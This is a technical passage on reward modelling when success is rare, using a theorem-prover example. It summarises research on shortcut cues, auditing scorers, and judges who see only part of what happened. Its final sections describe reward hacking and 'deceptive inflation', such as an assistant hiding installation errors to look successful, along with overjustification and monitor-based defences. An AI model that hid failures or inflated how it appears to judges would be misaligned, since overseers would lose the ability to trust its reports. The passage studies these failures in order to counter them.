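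The loss also favours lowering scores over raising them. That helps when the written reward scores failures too high, but slows learning when it scores a rare kind of success too low. In a sparse task, a written reward is therefore a better starting point than no reward if it brings the policy closer to real success. Such a reward is easy to write for reaching a key, but nobody can write a simple formula that credits partial proofs only when they lead to valid ones.

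### Reasons attached to preferences

Scarce successes also make it easy for a reward model to latch onto an irrelevant cue, such as a notation that all ten valid proofs happen to use. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask the judge for a short reason along with each choice. A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the reward model represents a clip as a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

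$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training makes the score from the first part predict the judge's choice. The stricter of two versions also makes the scores from the remainder equal for the two clips, so the remainder cannot explain the choice.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up or place the larger of two cubes, and the reason given for each choice was always that the cube is larger. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The colours were then swapped. On the picking task, the reward model ranked 82% of the new pairs correctly, compared with 60% for a similar model trained without reasons. It still reached 78% when only a quarter of the choices came with reasons. The placing task probably contributed to the gain, because no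 single colour could explain the choices in both tasks.

All the reasons were synthetic. Every pair in this test compared a robot handling the right cube with one handling the wrong cube, so success was never rare. If ten valid proofs shared a notation, an expert's reason could help the reward model credit the sound logic rather than the notation, but the model would still have to learn to recognise sound logic from ten examples.

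### Removing known shortcuts

If the designers know which cues are irrelevant, they can penalise the reward model for using them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure cues such as length with simple rules and cues such as sycophancy with a language model. For a preferred answer y₁, a rejected answer y₂ and cues s_j, the training loss is roughly

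$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)-\lambda_1K(y_1,y_2)\big) + \lambda_2\sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r,s_j)^2$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar cues. The reward model must therefore separate such answers by a wider margin, which it can do only with other features. The second term penalises any correlation between the score and each cue.

The resulting scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. The model was 87.8% accurate on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 87.0% for the next best method. It also had the highest average on RM-Bench, a test with more misleading style cues. But it scored only 46.9% on the hardest RM-Bench pairs, where another model reached 53.0%, so removing the measured correlations did not make it reliable when style and quality conflicted.

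Success was not rare in the main experiments. When success is rare, a low correlation between a scorer's decisions and output length is weak evidence that the scorer doesn't favour long outputs. Suppose a scorer accepts the longest 0.1% of outputs and rejects the rest, and lengths are normally distributed. Its decisions depend entirely on length, but their correlation with length is only 0.11. A policy trained on this scorer would still learn to write extremely long proofs.

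### Bayesian non-negative reward models

Nobody can list every misleading cue in advance. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead build the reward from hidden factors that the model learns without labels for any particular cue:

$$r(y) = \sum_k \theta_k(y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k(y) \ge 0,\quad \Phi_k \ge 0$$

Here θ_k(y) is how strongly factor k is present in the answer, and Φ_k is how much that factor counts in all answers. The model is Bayesian, so it learns a probability distribution for each of these quantities instead of a single value. The priors favour values close to zero, so only a few factors affect each score unless the comparisons support more.

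On RM-Bench pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model. Training on 1,000 comparisons gave about the same accuracy on RewardBench as training on 20,000 with the ordinary method. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a policy trained on this reward and one from the original policy. On average, they preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of the pairs and the original's in 31%.

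The rewards in this method are sparse only in the sense that few features matter, and the main experiments do not include cases where success is rare. The prior favours values near zero, which could do harm in such cases. If validity decides only 14 of 6,800 comparisons, the data provide little evidence for a factor that represents validity, and the prior may suppress that factor along with the irrelevant ones.

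### Auditing the theorem prover

Whichever correction the designers use, they need to check whether it worked, and when success is rare it matters a great deal which outputs they check. If an expert reads 100 of the reference policy's proofs that the original scorer accepted, about nine are valid on average. The standard error of the estimated precision is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.091 \times 0.909}{100}} \approx 0.029$$

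or about 3 percentage points. If the expert finds exactly nine, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 16%. This is enough to show that the scorer is usually wrong about apparent successes.

If the expert instead reads 100 random attempts, they will find 0.1 valid proofs on average and have a 90% chance of finding none. After a refit, the expert has to read a fresh sample of accepted proofs, since the scorer has trained on the old one and the policy may have changed.

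The audit of accepted proofs cannot reveal valid proofs that the scorer rejects. Suppose the success rate were really 0.2% and the scorer rejected half of all valid proofs. It would still accept about 100 valid and 998 false proofs in 100,000 attempts, so the audit would give the same result. About one in 990 rejected attempts would be a valid proof. To rule this out with 95% confidence, an expert would have to read about 3,000 rejected attempts and find no valid proofs among them.

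An easier check is to give the scorer valid proofs from elsewhere. If it accepts 100 out of 100, it probably rejects fewer than 3% of valid proofs of that kind. It could still reject the policy's own valid proofs if they use an unfamiliar approach.

### When the judge cannot see everything

The audit relies on the expert always recognising a valid proof. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when judges see only part of what the AI system did. In its main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A judge who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failed installation.

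Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched system 0. If the judge sees no error and thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is untouched, the estimated value is −0.5. Hiding the error therefore raises the assistant's apparent return from −5 to −0.5 without changing the real one. With G for the true return and G_obs for the judge's estimate, Lang and colleagues define two errors:

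$$E^+ = \max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\;G-G_{\text{obs}})$$

In the example, the overestimation error E⁺ is 4.5. Standard RLHF, even with unlimited comparisons, trains the policy to maximise G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the judge, a policy that maximises G_obs but not G must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better and increases the judge's overestimation. In overjustification, it reduces the judge's underestimation but lowers the true return, for example by filling the output with needless logs.

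In the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, compares deceptive inflation to a child who sweeps dirt under the furniture, and overjustification to one who keeps carrying a broom past his parents while they watch television. He stresses that the definition of deceptive inflation does not require the AI system to understand the judge's beliefs. The system can learn the behaviour by trial and error, because training reinforces whatever raises the judge's estimate. Filan, the interviewer, objects that overjustification might be worth accepting for designers who want to know what a system is doing before they build the next one.

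When success is rare, even a careful expert's mistakes matter. Suppose the expert recognises every valid proof but misses the flaw in 5% of false ones. Among 100 accepted proofs, the expert then counts about 14 as valid, but nearly five of those are false. If the success rate were 30%, the same expert would wrongly count only about one accepted proof in 850. Reading more proofs narrows the confidence interval but does not correct this error.

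Online relabelling cannot correct it either. Even if the scorer learned to reject every false proof that the expert recognises, it would accept about 50 false proofs along with 100 valid ones in 100,000 attempts. Its precision would be 67%, but the expert would measure it as 100%. Further training could then move the policy towards those false proofs, and the expert's labels would not reveal this shift.

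### Proposed replies

Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what the judge believes. If the designers know how the judge interprets each observation, they can sometimes recover the true return from the comparisons, up to a constant. In other cases, very different returns fit the same comparisons, and a policy trained on the wrong one can do arbitrarily badly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach for cases where the designers do not know exactly what the judge believes. Its guarantee requires a belief model flexible enough to cover the judge's real beliefs. Ordinary RLHF treats the judge as fully informed, so it does not meet that requirement when the judge misses something.

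Judges can also be wrong about the future. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem arises whenever judges are very uncertain about what happened or what will happen next, and proposes hindsight simulation as a remedy.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that hand-specified belief models do not carry over to open-ended tasks. It instead trains a monitor to look for deception in the full record of a run. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims and penalises the policy for those it confirms. The full record would reveal a hidden error message. In the theorem-proving task, however, the expert already has the whole proof, so the monitor would help only if it could find flaws that the expert missed and the verifier could confirm them.
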